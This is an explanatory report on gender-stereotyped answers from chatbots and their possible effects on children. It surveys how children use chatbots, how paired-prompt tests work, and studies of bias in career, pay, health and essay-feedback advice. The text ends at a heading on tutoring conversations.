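# Gender-stereotyped chatbot answers and their effects on children who learn with language models

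## How children learn with chatbots and what counts as a gender-stereotyped answer

A chatbot is a computer program that answers requests in ordinary language. The best-known ones, such as ChatGPT and Gemini, run on large language models, which produce text by predicting it one piece at a time. Children ask them to explain homework, comment on essays, make up stories and give advice. A gender stereotype is a widely shared belief about what girls or boys are like, are good at or should do. Researchers who have tested chatbots find that some answers change with the child's gender in ways that match these stereotypes.

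Whether gender-stereotyped answers harm children is a separate and harder question. Psychologists have studied for decades how children absorb stereotypes, but mostly from parents, teachers, books and television, and ChatGPT has been public only since late 2022. Judging the harm therefore requires combining evidence from several fields, and the conclusion depends a good deal on how that evidence is combined.

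### How many children use chatbots, and for what

The most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13, but many children start earlier. In a survey of 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17, Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) put use at 36% among 9-year-olds, 55% among 11-year-olds and 73% among 13-year-olds. The institute belongs to the US non-profit Common Sense Media. In a separate census of 1,204 children in the same age range, Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) found that 58% of 9- to 12-year-olds had used a chatbot, compared with "nearly half" in the institute's survey. The institute's survey dealt largely with free time, which may explain the gap.

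British figures are higher still. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, reported in *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) that children were ahead of adults in taking up the technology. Ofcom surveyed 2,004 children aged 8 to 17 and their parents, and 81% of the children who go online had used a chatbot in the previous six months, according to Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026). Of those users, 35% used one daily and 82% weekly, according to a Bengali-language report by the Bangladeshi news site bdnews24.com (2026).

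For the rest of Europe, the best source is EU Kids Online, a research network that has surveyed children's internet use since 2006. Its comparative study of 28,465 children aged 10 to 16 in 19 countries found that about two-thirds regularly use AI tools (EU Kids Online, 2026). *European children's use and understanding of Generative AI*, an earlier release from the network (EU Kids Online, 2026), found that use differed much more by age (45% of 9- to 10-year-olds had used generative AI in the past month, compared with 86% of 15- to 16-year-olds) than by gender (74% of girls, 70% of boys).

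The table also includes two surveys of teenagers only, one by the US polling organisation Pew Research Center and one by the British pollster Survation. Forrest (2026) reports the Survation results in *What UK Teenagers think in 2026*.

| Survey | Children | Schoolwork | Advice or support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media | US, 9–17, March 2026 | 85% of AI users | Of AI users: 57% on health or body, 49% on their future or goals, 37% on feelings or personal problems |
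| Ofcom, as reported by Children of the Digital Age | UK, 8–17, August–September 2026 | 53% of chatbot users | 9% of chatbot users, for company or someone to talk to |
| Forrest | UK, 13–18, July 2026 | 51% of all teenagers | No figure |
| EU Kids Online | 17 European countries, 9–16, 2025 | In the past month, 33% of all children to write essays or stories, 35% to summarise or explain a text | In the past month, 15% on worries, 15% on health or fitness |
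| Pew Research Center | US, 13–17, September–October 2025 | 54% of all teenagers | 12% for emotional support or advice |

Some of these percentages refer to all children and others only to users, so the rows are not directly comparable. Common Sense Media's 85% works out at roughly 73% of all American 9- to 17-year-olds, and Ofcom's 53% at about 43% of British children who go online. Common Sense Media also counted writing assistants and the AI summaries above search results, which raises its figure. Even so, around half of teenagers in both countries now do schoolwork with these tools, and the British share has risen fast from the 29% that Forrest reports for 2023.

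Estimates of how many children ask chatbots for advice depend almost entirely on what kind of advice the survey asks about. Sandle (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support*, reports that nearly 3% of adolescents surveyed in England had used a chatbot for mental health support. Internet Matters' *Me Myself AI* (2025) found that 23% of British children who use chatbots had sought advice of some kind from them. The American figure for advice about the future or goals, 49% of users (about two in five of all the children surveyed), probably matters most here, because beliefs about what girls and boys should become bear directly on that sort of advice.

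It is also easy to overstate how much children rely on chatbots for schoolwork. *Kids Are Turning to AI Before Adults for Homework Help* (Prothero, 2026) reports that nearly a quarter of American 9- to 17-year-olds would turn to a chatbot before a trusted adult. But in a separate survey of 1,017 teenagers, Common Sense Media's *Schoolwork and Skills That Matter* (2026), only 10% said they tried an AI tool first when stuck. That survey also let them answer that they worked the problem out alone, asked a friend or searched the internet, and many chose one of those answers.

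That survey is the most useful source on how teenagers use AI for schoolwork. Among those who do, 45% get ideas for starting an assignment, 43% check finished answers, 40% get feedback on their own writing, and 25% hand in an AI answer unchanged. Most (68%) use general-purpose chatbots, while only 14% use purpose-built tutors such as Khanmigo. Tests of ordinary consumer chatbots therefore cover what most of these teenagers use, and tests of chatbot feedback cover a common use.

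### How a stereotype gets into an answer

A language model learns from billions of sentences that people wrote. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it gives a high probability to the words that come next in those sentences. If the sentences pair "she" with nursing more often than with engineering, the model learns to do the same, even though nobody programmed a rule about women. *Do language models have an issue with gender?* (Hafner, 2025) gives the example of sentences that begin "women are". The training text includes feminist blogs and health websites but also misogynistic forums, so a sexist continuation is likely. Hafner considers this a result of the ordinary way the model learns to write rather than a malfunction.

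Developers then train the model further, using examples and ratings of good and bad answers, so that it stops producing the insulting continuations. This changes what the model tends to write but does not necessarily remove the underlying associations. Hafner and two colleagues tested for remaining associations in 16 models, including versions of GPT-2, Llama and Mistral, by measuring how likely each model was to complete a sentence in different ways. For instance, the models overwhelmingly favored "a man" as the completion of "The person that has testosterone is". All 16 treated gender as binary and fixed by biology, and the larger models did so more strongly.

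That result only makes it plausible that the chatbots children use have hidden associations. The models tested were older than today's, and completing a sentence about hormones is very different from explaining fractions to a ten-year-old. To find out whether such associations affect answers about schoolwork, researchers have to test chatbots on schoolwork.

An answer can depend on who is asking only if the model also has a gender cue, which is anything that indicates the user's gender, such as a name, a pronoun, a stated identity or a stored memory. The cue can affect the answer because it is part of the text from which the model predicts. A girl may sign her essay, mention that she plays for the girls' football team, or have told the chatbot her name weeks ago in a conversation from which it kept notes. *Generative AI And Young People In Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026), a survey by AISF, Netsafe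 and The Light Project of 1,202 people aged 13 to 24, nearly all under 18, found that many had entered personal details into AI tools, including names, ages and photos. Twelve percent had entered a photo or selfie, and 13% had entered their feelings or worries. The sample was self-selected and 70% female, so the percentages may not apply to other teenagers.

### Three kinds of stereotyped answer

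The simplest kind of gender-stereotyped answer is a general claim about girls or boys. For example, a child might ask why there are more boys in the school chess club, and the chatbot might reply that boys are naturally more logical. Because the stereotype is explicit, the child or a parent can notice and dispute it. Developers have also worked hardest to suppress this kind of answer.

A chatbot may also answer the same question differently depending on who asks. For example, Emma and Jack might each write that they are 12, like maths and animals, and want job ideas. Emma's list might start with veterinary nurse and primary teacher, and Jack's with data scientist and zoologist. Neither list contains anything false or insulting, so someone would have to compare the two to find the problem, and neither child sees the other's list.

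The remaining kind of stereotyped answer is a skewed cast of characters or examples. A teacher asks for ten word problems about people at work, and in nine of them the engineer is a man and the person packing lunches is a woman. This skew doesn't depend on any cue about the user, since every child gets the same cast. Detecting it requires counting across many examples, because a single story with a male engineer doesn't show a skew.

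People disagree about which standard to use in judging the last two kinds. Some differences between answers are appropriate, as when a girl and a boy each ask about puberty. For casts of characters, one can compare the share of women among fictional nurses with an even split or with the share among real nurses, and the same stories can pass by one measure and fail by the other. A report of bias is therefore incomplete unless it names the comparison used.

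Gender-stereotyped answers can harm boys too. A chatbot may offer a boy shorter and easier books based on the stereotype that boys dislike reading. If it never suggests nursing or childcare to him, it narrows his choices, as a list without engineering narrows Emma's. The most serious case may be a boy who asks for help. If he writes that he is miserable at school and gets tips on toughening up, where a girl would be advised to talk to someone, he has received worse advice when it mattered. These examples are also invented. A study that scores only how girls fare would miss all of them.

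### The paired-prompt test

Researchers use a paired-prompt test to find out whether answers depend on who is asking. They send a model the same request twice, changing only the gender cue, so a reliable difference between the answers must come from that cue.

"Reliable" takes some work. Chatbots normally choose words with an element of chance, so the same prompt gives different answers on different runs, and one pair proves nothing. The researcher has to repeat each version many times, score every answer on some scale (how often it mentions engineering, how hard the exercise is, how warm the praise) and take the difference between the two averages:

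difference = average score with the girl cue − average score with the boy cue

If 100 runs with "Jack" mention engineering 30 times and 100 runs with "Emma" mention it 18 times, the difference is −12 percentage points. Its standard error, the typical size of chance variation, is about 6 points. A gap of two standard errors or more would occur by chance about one time in twenty if the name made no difference. The researcher would have learned almost nothing from ten runs per name with counts of three and two.

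Names are imperfect cues for gender because they also suggest ethnicity, social class and age. Careful testers therefore use several names for each gender, or have the user state a gender outright. A third version with no gender cue is also useful. If its answers resemble those for boys, the model is changing its advice for girls; if they fall halfway between those for boys and girls, it is changing its advice for both.

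The test cannot detect general claims about gender or a skewed cast of characters if every user gets the same ones. To find those, researchers have to read the answers and count the examples. The test also usually relies on prompts that adults wrote and sent one at a time, whereas a child may chat for an hour, misspell many words and never mention gender. Because no child reads the answers, the test cannot show how a child would interpret even a large and certain difference between them.

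### From answer to harm

Much of the confusion in this area comes from failing to distinguish internalisation, awareness of stereotypes, ability self-concept and self-esteem. Internalisation means coming to believe a stereotype and applying it to oneself. A child can be aware of a stereotype without internalising it. For example, a girl can report that people think boys are better at maths, and think those people are wrong. Ability self-concept is a child's belief about how good they are at a particular subject, which researchers measure with statements such as "I am good at maths". Self-esteem is a person's overall sense of their own worth, measured with statements more like "I am happy with the person I am". A girl may rate herself poor at maths and still think well of herself, so a finding of lower confidence in maths does not establish lower self-esteem.

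The claim that stereotyped answers harm children then has five links, each of which calls for its own kind of evidence.

1. The model gives such answers. Paired-prompt tests and counts of characters in stories bear on this.
2. Children meet them often enough to matter. The surveys above show that children are there to meet them, but not how many of the answers on their screens carry a stereotype. Records of real conversations would be needed for that.
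3. Children believe them. The relevant work is on children's trust in chatbots, and on bias transfer, the movement of a stereotype from a model's output into what its user writes or believes.
4. Children apply them to themselves. Here the evidence comes from developmental psychology, above all from experiments in which children hear a stereotyped message and then describe their own interests or abilities.
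5. Their self-esteem, effort, learning or choices change. Studies that follow pupils over years, and experiments in classrooms, address this, though nearly all of them concern people and books.

No published study appears to have followed children along the whole chain. Strong evidence for one link does not make up for weak evidence for another. Someone who thought each of the five links was 80% likely, given the ones before it, should see only about a 33% chance that all five hold. Children also pick up gender stereotypes early and from many sources, so the harm a chatbot does is whatever it adds to what they would have absorbed anyway. That could be very little, or it could be more than the wording suggests if advice addressed to one child by name influences that child more than a character in a picture book does.

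The chain leaves out another route, which may be shorter. If a tutor gives girls easier maths problems, they get less practice at hard ones and can fall behind without believing any stereotype about girls and maths. Similarly, the boy with the short book list loses hours of reading whether or not he comes to think that reading is for girls.

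## Tests of career, money and health advice given to girls and boys

The clearest evidence about personal advice comes from asking a chatbot what a child could be when they grow up. In 2023, Due, Das and colleagues (*Evaluation of Large Language Models*, 2024) gave ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5, a child's first name and age and asked for a list of ten things the child could become. They used ten popular girls' names and ten popular boys' names for each age and sent each prompt eight times. They tested English and Danish at ages 10 and 15, Catalan at 12 and 16, and Hindi at 16, because pupils in those school systems change schools or choose courses at about those ages. They then counted how many of the ten suggestions in each of the 1,120 lists were in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM).

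The model gave more STEM suggestions for boys' names than for girls' names in all four languages. In English, the median list contained three, which was near the upper quartile for girls and the lower quartile for boys. Due and colleagues don't report an average gap, but a rough estimate from their results is that the name's gender accounts for about 26% of the variation between lists in Hindi, 21% in English, 17% in Catalan and 10% in Danish. The Hindi prompts also contained gendered pronouns, which gave the model a stronger cue.

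The gap was mainly in technology and engineering, where boys got more suggestions. Science suggestions were about even for 10-year-olds, but by 15 boys got more of those too. Girls got more suggestions in animal care, environmental work, art and writing, and boys got more in sport. Some differences appeared only within a category. In the English lists for 10-year-olds, girls and boys got nearly the same number of suggestions for specialised doctors (24 and 25.5), but 13 of the girls' suggestions were for paediatrician, compared with 3 of the boys'. Some results did not follow the stereotype. All 160 English lists for 10-year-olds included astronaut, and at that age only girls got suggestions for law.

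### Why one pair of answers proves little

In the two lists that stood out, Aiden, aged 15, got eight STEM jobs and Isabella, also 15, got two. This pair is very weak evidence of gender bias on its own, however damning it looks, because two lists for the same name also differ.

In a small pilot, Due and colleagues asked for ten jobs for a 9-year-old called Anna or John, ten times for each name and always in a new chat. Anna's lists contained 2.4 STEM jobs on average and John's 3.6. Lists for the same name typically differed from their own average by about one job (the standard deviation was 1.07).

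With that much random variation, one list for Anna and one for John would differ by two or more jobs about a third of the time even if the name made no difference. If the gap of 1.2 is real, about a third of single pairs would still show a tie or put Anna ahead. Someone who compares only one pair of lists can therefore easily see a bias where there is none or miss a real one.

With more runs per name, the standard error of the gap shrinks:

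standard error = 1.07 × √(2 ÷ runs per name)

| Runs per name | Standard error, in jobs | A gap of 1.2 jobs, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.51 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 2.5 |
| 80 | 0.17 | 7.1 |

Ten runs were therefore enough to suggest a real difference between Anna and John, but no number of runs with only those two names could suggest one between girls and boys, since two names can differ in associations other than gender. For the main study, the researchers used ten names per gender and 80 lists per group, giving them a good chance of detecting a gap as small as half a job.

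### Newer tests of career advice

GPT-3.5 is now several generations old. Science in School (2026), a European magazine for science teachers, says developers have since taken some corrective measures but calls the problem "far from solved". Two larger or more recent tests support that view, though neither is as careful as the 2024 study.

The larger test appears in *The illusion of AI, an uncomfortable reflection* (2026), by the communications consultancy LLYC. LLYC released the report for International Women's Day, opened it with a manifesto against AI bias and mentioned several of its own AI products in it. LLYC therefore had reasons to prefer striking findings, though that doesn't make them wrong.

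For *If reality doesn't change, neither will the answers*, LLYC used simulated profiles of young people to pose 100 dilemmas to versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Mistral and Llama during 2025. The test covered 12 countries in Europe and the Americas and two age groups, 16 to 20 and 21 to 25. LLYC also posed 14 questions that required short answers, such as a profession, a skill or a number.

LLYC reports that the models recommended engineering to male users twice as often as to female users, and health careers to female users about three times as often as to male users. They also steered women towards the social sciences up to three times more often. When asked whether one can earn money from doing what one loves, the models gave boys ideas such as graphic design or an online business, and suggested videos about fashion and urban dance, or collaborations with brands, to girls.

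Young women who said they were interested in STEM received encouragement, but the answers they received were up to 1,000 characters longer than the rest. LLYC attributes the extra length to warnings and advice on resilience. The text of the answers doesn't show whether a 16-year-old girl would find such advice useful or conclude that she will need protection in engineering.

LLYC's totals raise some doubts about its method. It reports 9,600 answers to the 100 dilemmas, but asking five models each dilemma once for every combination of 12 countries, two age groups and two genders would have produced 24,000. Many combinations must therefore lack an answer, and there was little room for repeats. The results for the short questions are more reliable because LLYC collected 5,040 answers, or 360 per question, which is probably enough to detect a doubling when it pools the countries and models.

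The report's claims about single countries are less reliable. LLYC sorted the answers into 34 themes across 12 countries, which makes 408 possible comparisons between girls and boys. About 20 of these would pass the usual threshold of two standard errors even if gender had no effect. For example, the finding that answers to girls in Chile mentioned autonomy 28% less than the global average could easily be due to chance. Most of the age range is adult, so the findings apply more to school leavers and students than to children.

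Plan International, a children's rights organisation, published a study in October 2026 that tested a newer model, ChatGPT 5.3. Sisó (2026), in *Un nuevo informe revela sesgos de género en la IA*, describes the answers as given to adolescents. Demokraatti's *Selvitys* (2026), a Finnish news report, gives the fullest account of the method. ChatGPT suggested careers such as nursing or childcare to users who identified themselves as girls, and careers such as doctor or firefighter to those who identified themselves as boys. Plan used a private browser window so that earlier conversations could not influence the answers. This is a sensible control, but a child who stays signed in may get answers that also draw on weeks of stored chats.

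Demokraatti does not state how many prompts Plan used or how often it repeated them. Without those numbers, nobody can tell how far the differences exceed random variation, and the example of Anna and John shows how much that matters. Plan's findings are more believable because they point in the same direction as those of Due and colleagues and of LLYC, but they do not show whether the skew has grown or shrunk since GPT-3.5.

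### Advice about pay

In Plan's test, ChatGPT also encouraged boys to ask for higher pay than it encouraged girls to ask for, according to Demokraatti, which gives no amounts. The better evidence on pay concerns adults. The Next Web's *ChatGPT advises women to ask for lower salaries, study finds* (2025) describes a test by the AI researcher Ivan Yamshchikov and his team at a German technical university. They gave five models user profiles with the same education, experience and job, changed only the gender, and asked what salary the person should aim for in a negotiation. The models consistently advised women to ask for less than men.

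Researchers were still finding such differences in late 2026. Broderick (2026) reports on a new study in *Study finds AI gives men and women different salary negotiation advice*. El Mostrador's *La IA refleja estereotipos de género al hacer currículos* (2026) covers an investigation that found gender differences in the CVs AI writes, the scores it gives applicants and the pay it recommends.

Few 13-year-olds negotiate a salary, so these results apply to children mostly indirectly. A teenager might ask what to charge for babysitting or mowing a lawn, or what a job she is considering would pay. Nobody seems to have tested questions like these with enough repeats to tell whether the adult pattern also appears in answers to teenagers.

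### Exercise, eating disorders and low mood

In Plan's study, when asked about managing weight, ChatGPT more often recommended light exercise such as walking and dancing to girls, while it recommended strength training and competitive sport to boys. Demokraatti reports that ChatGPT sometimes warned girls about eating disorders but never warned boys. Plan's researchers think this could reinforce the mistaken idea that eating disorders mainly affect girls.

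The difference in warnings about eating disorders is easier to defend than the difference in exercise advice. Eating disorders are more common among girls, and a doctor might reasonably think of them sooner with a girl who wants to lose weight. But boys get them too and may be slower to recognise them, so the higher risk among girls does not justify leaving a one-sentence warning out of the answers to boys. As for exercise, girls need strong muscles and bones as much as boys do, and a wish to lose weight is no reason to recommend dancing to girls and weights to boys.

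Europa Press' *La IA aconseja música a las chicas y deporte a los chicos* (2026), which appears to describe the same study, reports that ChatGPT suggested music to a teenage girl who wrote that she felt "sad and useless". It suggested sport to boys who asked the same thing, though neither suggestion is bad in itself.

LLYC found that models tended to sympathise with young women in distress, using phrases such as "I understand you", and to give young men instructions. When users described harassment, the models recommended self-defence to men 40% more often than to women and gave men fewer safety warnings. This advice resembles the tips on toughening up given to an unhappy boy, but following it could also get him hurt.

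The headline of LLYC's press release *AI amplifies gender bias for young women* (2026) describes young women as "fragile in 56% of cases", the best-known figure from LLYC's report. In the full report, this figure appears in a discussion of intimate conflicts and gender dilemmas, where LLYC also puts the rate at almost four times that for young men. It is not the share of all answers that call a girl fragile, and it does not show how chatbots answer girls' questions about schoolwork, such as photosynthesis.

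Plan also surveyed about 100 young people on four continents, and more than half said they used AI for emotional support. Pew's much larger survey of American teenagers found that 12% did. Plan's sample is too small and spread out to show how common this is. Most of its respondents were positive about AI, especially for homework, but most also thought that AI companies do too little to protect young people.

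### How often it happens in ordinary use

The tests described so far used questions that researchers chose because the answers could differ by gender. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, could study ordinary use instead. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) used real requests to ChatGPT and varied only the user's name, which the chatbot can store in its memory. Another language model then judged whether the differences between answers reflected a harmful stereotype. Human raters agreed with its judgements about gender more than 90% of the time.

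Harmful stereotypes turned up in about 0.1% of cases overall, and in about 1% for some kinds of task with older models. Open-ended tasks such as writing a story had the highest rates. In one case, an older model asked for five simple "ECE" projects gave a user called Jessica projects in early childhood education and a user called William projects in electrical and computer engineering.

OpenAI's rate of 0.1% and the gap that Due and colleagues found seem hard to reconcile because the two studies measured different things. OpenAI averaged over all kinds of requests, including fixing code and translating letters, where a name can have little effect on the answer. Due and colleagues chose a question on which gender stereotypes are strong. OpenAI also looked for harmful stereotypes within each pair of answers, so a list with two STEM jobs and a list with four might both be rated harmless, even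 if girls nearly always got the list with two.

The low rate is still good evidence that most answers do not vary by gender in a harmful way. If it applied to children, a child who sent ten requests a day would get about four answers a year with harmful gender-based differences at 0.1%, or 37 at 1%. A child who mainly wants stories or advice about the future would be closer to the higher figure. The study did not separate children from adults, and it came from the company whose product it tested, so an outside check on recent conversations with teenagers would be very useful.

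### Do the answers only mirror real jobs?

One defence of the career answers is that most nurses are women and most engineers are men, so a chatbot that suggests nursing more often to girls is only reflecting the current workforce.

Due and colleagues summarise a 2023 study by Kotek and colleagues, who gave four models sentences about two people in different jobs, such as a doctor and a nurse, and asked which of them "she" or "he" referred to. The models followed job stereotypes more often than the real shares of women and men in those jobs would justify. One likely reason is that a model asked for a single answer picks the most probable one. If 85% of nurses are women, the best guess for any one nurse is a woman, and a model that always makes that guess will treat 100% of nurses as women. The models in the study are old, and working out a pronoun is a different task from giving advice, but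 the same thing could happen when a chatbot has room for only a few suggestions.

The lists for children also differ from the labour market in other ways. If ChatGPT had followed job statistics, it would have suggested shop assistant and driver far more often than astronaut, which appeared in every English list for a 10-year-old. In Plan's test, ChatGPT 5.3 tended to reserve doctor for boys, although about half of doctors in many rich countries are women.

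The larger problem is that a 10-year-old who asks what she can become wants options that might suit her, not a forecast. Her gender is a poor guide to those options. Today's workforce reflects choices people made over the past 40 years, some of them when employers and colleges were openly hostile to women.

A child's sex is some guide to which careers will interest them. *Men and Things, Women and People* (Su, Rounds and Armstrong, 2009), a meta-analysis of interest questionnaires, found that men were much more interested in engineering on average, though the differences for science and mathematics were small. How far stereotypes produce such differences is a separate question. But even a large difference between averages leaves a lot of overlap. If 10 out of 100 girls and 20 out of 100 boys would enjoy engineering, an adviser who mentions it only to the boys misses a third of the children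 who would like it and bores 80 boys who wouldn't. Mentioning it to everyone adds only one line to a list.

A chatbot can also use better information than gender, such as a child's favourite subject. When Due and colleagues added a subject such as mathematics to the prompt, all ten suggestions were in that field. They left these prompts out of the main study because the lists became too specific to compare, so they did not measure whether a girl and a boy who both like maths get the same ten suggestions. LLYC's finding of longer, more cautious answers to young women in STEM suggests that stating an interest may not remove every difference.

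Due and colleagues raise a fairer comparison, between a chatbot's advice and the advice the child would otherwise get. They cite research in which parents were more likely to expect sons than daughters to work in STEM, even when the children did equally well in mathematics. A mildly skewed chatbot might be no worse than parents, and for some girls it might be better. Due and colleagues respond that people expect bias in other people and are better at detecting it there than in chatbots. That is plausible, though a parent's low expectations are also much harder to correct than a model's bias.

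The defence that chatbot answers reflect real statistics is weakest for pay. In Yamshchikov's test, the two applicants had the same education, experience and job, so differences in interests or training could not explain why the woman was advised to request less. Women do earn less than men on average, so the lower figure in a sense reproduces the statistics. But a woman who followed the advice would start the negotiation lower, and her salary could then become part of the statistics that supposedly justified the advice.

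## Tests of feedback on schoolwork and of lesson content

Researchers have found that chatbots' comments on essays change with the writer's gender, even though the chatbot has the essay itself to judge and gender adds almost nothing about what the essay needs. The differences are mostly small and mainly in tone, and studies disagree on whether girls or boys get more controlling comments.

### One added sentence about the writer

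In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) asked four models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama) to comment as a middle-school English teacher on 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders, who are mostly 13 or 14. Half the essays were letters to a principal about compulsory community service, and half argued that a face-like hill on Mars is a natural landform. The researchers gave each model a plain prompt, then repeated it with one added sentence, such as "The student is female" or "The student is male". The plain, female and male prompts produced 7,200 sets of comments for the gender comparison.

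To find differences in that much text, they looked for words that were unusually common in one group of comments. A word's odds are the number of times it appears divided by the number of times any other word appears, and the method compares the odds in the two groups:

log-odds ratio = ln(odds in girls' feedback) − ln(odds in boys' feedback)

If "love" appears 60 times in 100,000 words of feedback to girls and 20 times in 100,000 words of feedback to boys, the odds of the word appearing are three times as high for girls, and the log-odds ratio is about 1.1. Dividing that ratio by its standard error, about 0.26, gives a z-score of 4.3. Tan and colleagues kept words with a z-score above 1.96 or below -1.96.

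Ratios are unreliable for rare words, because a word that appears three times in one group and never in the other has an enormous ratio. The method corrects for this by moving each estimate towards the word's frequency in both groups combined, which mainly affects rare words. Some words would still pass the threshold by chance, so the researchers focused on words that passed for more than one model.

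The 20 words most typical of feedback to girls include "love", "wonderful", "appreciate", "empathy", "respectful", "I" and "we". Feedback to girls used "specific", "explain", "example", "claim", "detail" and "data" less often than feedback to boys. One comment to a girl began "I love your confidence in expressing your opinion!", while one to a boy read "Try providing additional evidence or examples from the article to support this claim." GPT-3.5 suggested that one student presented as a girl write about how community service helps "girls like us".

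Tan and colleagues conclude that girls got more praise and less constructive criticism. The word lists mostly fit that conclusion, but the models may also have partly stereotyped boys as weaker writers. Five of the words that boys saw more often ("try", "good", "explain", "proofread" and "support") are also typical of the feedback to students described as low-achieving. "Consider", the word most typical of feedback to girls, is also the one most typical of feedback to high achievers.

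The shift was small. For each description, Tan and colleagues calculated the share of words in a comment that came from that description's list of 20, excluding filler words and words about the essay topics.

| Description of the student | Share with no description | Change when added, in points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmotivated | 5.80% | +4.26 | +73% |
| English language learner | 4.91% | +3.83 | +78% |
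| Learning disability | 3.26% | +3.33 | +102% |
| Low achievement | 10.61% | +2.37 | +22% |
| Hispanic | 1.71% | +2.01 | +118% |
| Black | 1.04% | +1.87 | +181% |
| Asian | 2.45% | +1.44 | +59% |
| Female | 6.08% | +0.58 | +9% |

Calling the student female raised the share by 0.575 percentage points, from 6.08% to about 6.65%, and calling the student male lowered it by 0.351 points, to about 5.73%. A girl would therefore see roughly one more of these words than a boy per 100 counted. Gender had the smallest effect of the eight descriptions, in both absolute and relative terms.

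The increase for girls is more than six times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the estimate is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the 20 words because their use differed in this feedback, then measured the difference in the same feedback. Testing those words on feedback to new essays would have been fairer.

The words also depended on the topic. For gender and race, the lists from the two writing tasks shared 24% to 38% of their words, compared with 63% to 72% for the other descriptions. Tan and colleagues found that many of the unshared words were near-synonyms, but "empathy" and "responsibility" suit a letter about community service better than an essay about Mars.

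The researchers also replaced the descriptions with names such as Emily, Juan and Lakisha. The effects were weaker, less consistent and often hard to distinguish from noise. This matters because a chatbot is more likely to have a name than any other cue.

All four models are now old. Sparks (2026), in *AI Changes Its Feedback on Students’ Writing When It Knows Their Race*, points out that the study left out the newest models, but that school tools such as MagicSchool commonly use models like those tested.

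### Swapping "he" for "she"

Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2026), in *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, used 600 student essays to test GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 8B, two versions of DeepSeek-R1, and newer models including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave the models gender cues in two ways.

In one experiment, researchers replaced the male words in 300 essays with female ones, so that "he" became "she" and "Seagoing Cowboys" became "Seagoing Cowgirls". They did the reverse with 300 essays that had female words. In the other experiment, they left the essays unchanged and described the writer as John from an all-boys school, Emily from an all-girls school or Alex from a mixed school.

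They compared the comments by means of sentence embeddings. An embedding model converts a text into a long list of numbers, here 3,072 of them, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. "Add more evidence" and "support this with examples" would end up close together, and "check your spelling" further away. Each list can serve as an arrow in space, and the angle between two arrows gives the distance between the texts:

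cosine distance = 1 − cosine of the angle

The distance is 0 when the arrows point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. The researchers tested whether a distance was larger than chance would produce by shuffling the comments between the two groups 5,000 times and recalculating the average each time.

Changing male words to female ones had a small to medium effect on the comments of all six models, but the reverse change had no clear effect on any of them. Du and colleagues connect this asymmetry with earlier research in which models treated the masculine as the default.

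The simpler explanation is that the asymmetry must come from differences between the two sets of essays, or from swapped texts that read oddly. If the models were reacting only to gender, the direction of the swap shouldn't matter, because a model isn't told which version came first and the distance between two comments is the same in both directions. "Seagoing Cowgirls" is a rare phrase, and a comment that quotes it will differ from one that quotes "Seagoing Cowboys" even if the advice is identical. The swapped words also often referred to someone in the essay rather than to its writer, so a reaction to them isn't necessarily a reaction to a girl's work.

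The shifts were also small compared with the models' ordinary variation. When Du and colleagues submitted the same essays twice, the average distance between the two sets of comments was 0.15 to 0.21, depending on the model. Changing male words to female ones added only about 0.01 to what shuffling produced.

Stated gender affected three of the six models. The effect was small for GPT-5 mini, medium for GPT-4o mini and large for Llama 3 8B. The John and Emily cues had no detectable effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro or either DeepSeek model. This is good evidence that models can be unaffected by such cues, though it doesn't show whether their developers designed them to be. Each cue combined a name, a pronoun and a type of school, so the type of school may account for some of the effect on the three affected models.

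### Who gets the more controlling comments

The distance between two comments doesn't indicate which is better, so Du and colleagues also read samples and counted phrases. As in the Tan study, the comments to girls were warmer and more personal, with more exclamations and uses of "I" and "you". Comments to boys had slightly more academic vocabulary.

Du and colleagues also distinguished autonomy-supportive phrases, such as "you could explore", from controlling ones, such as "you must". Psychologists draw this distinction because people tend to be better motivated when they feel a choice is their own. They report that boys got more of the supportive phrases, while girls more often got orders such as "Avoid overly complex sentences".

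The evidence for this is weak. In GPT-4o mini's comments, the rate of supportive language was 28 per 100 words for John, 27.1 for Emily and 25.5 for Alex, whose gender was unstated. Emily's rate was therefore slightly lower than John's but higher than Alex's. Even the 0.9 gap between John and Emily may overstate the typical difference, because the researchers counted only 50 samples per group and drew them from parts of the data where the groups had separated.

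Tan and colleagues' word lists suggest the opposite. Feedback to girls contained more of "consider" and "may", which leave the decision to the writer, while feedback to boys contained more of "try". Both studies therefore found warmer feedback to girls, but they differ on which gender gets more freedom. The claim that chatbots give girls orders and boys choices doesn't deserve much confidence until someone finds the same pattern with a larger sample.

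### Explanations for girls and for boys

A chatbot that explains a new topic has to estimate how much the student can follow, and a low estimate means easier material from the start. *LLMs are Biased Teachers* (Weissburg, Anand and colleagues, 2024) used two tasks to test how models choose the level. In one, a model acting as a teacher chose among ready-made explanations at different levels for "a female student" or "a male student". In the other, the model wrote its own explanation, and the researchers estimated the school grade it suited from the length of its words and sentences.

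One test used a collection of 3,555 news stories, each written at three levels of difficulty. GPT-4o chose simpler versions for female students than for male students, while Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B chose harder ones. When the models wrote their own explanations, Gemini and Llama again wrote more advanced ones for female students, and GPT-4o's results were mixed.

Weissburg and colleagues count both texts that are too easy and texts that are too hard as harmful, since a text that is too hard also wastes a student's time. That is reasonable, but their results don't show that models generally underestimate girls. The task was also rather artificial. The researchers told the model to choose a level for students based on its "estimation of their abilities", but gave it only a label for each student. A sensible teacher would have picked the same middle level for everyone. Some models'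 responses said that choosing on this basis would be wrong but still included a choice.

The researchers rank gender among the weakest of the biases they tested, well below income and disability. But the formula they give divides each difference by the spread within its own group of labels, which removes most of the information about how large the difference was. The scores show which students got harder texts, but not whether the gap was a tenth of a school grade or two full grades.

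### Tutoring conversations

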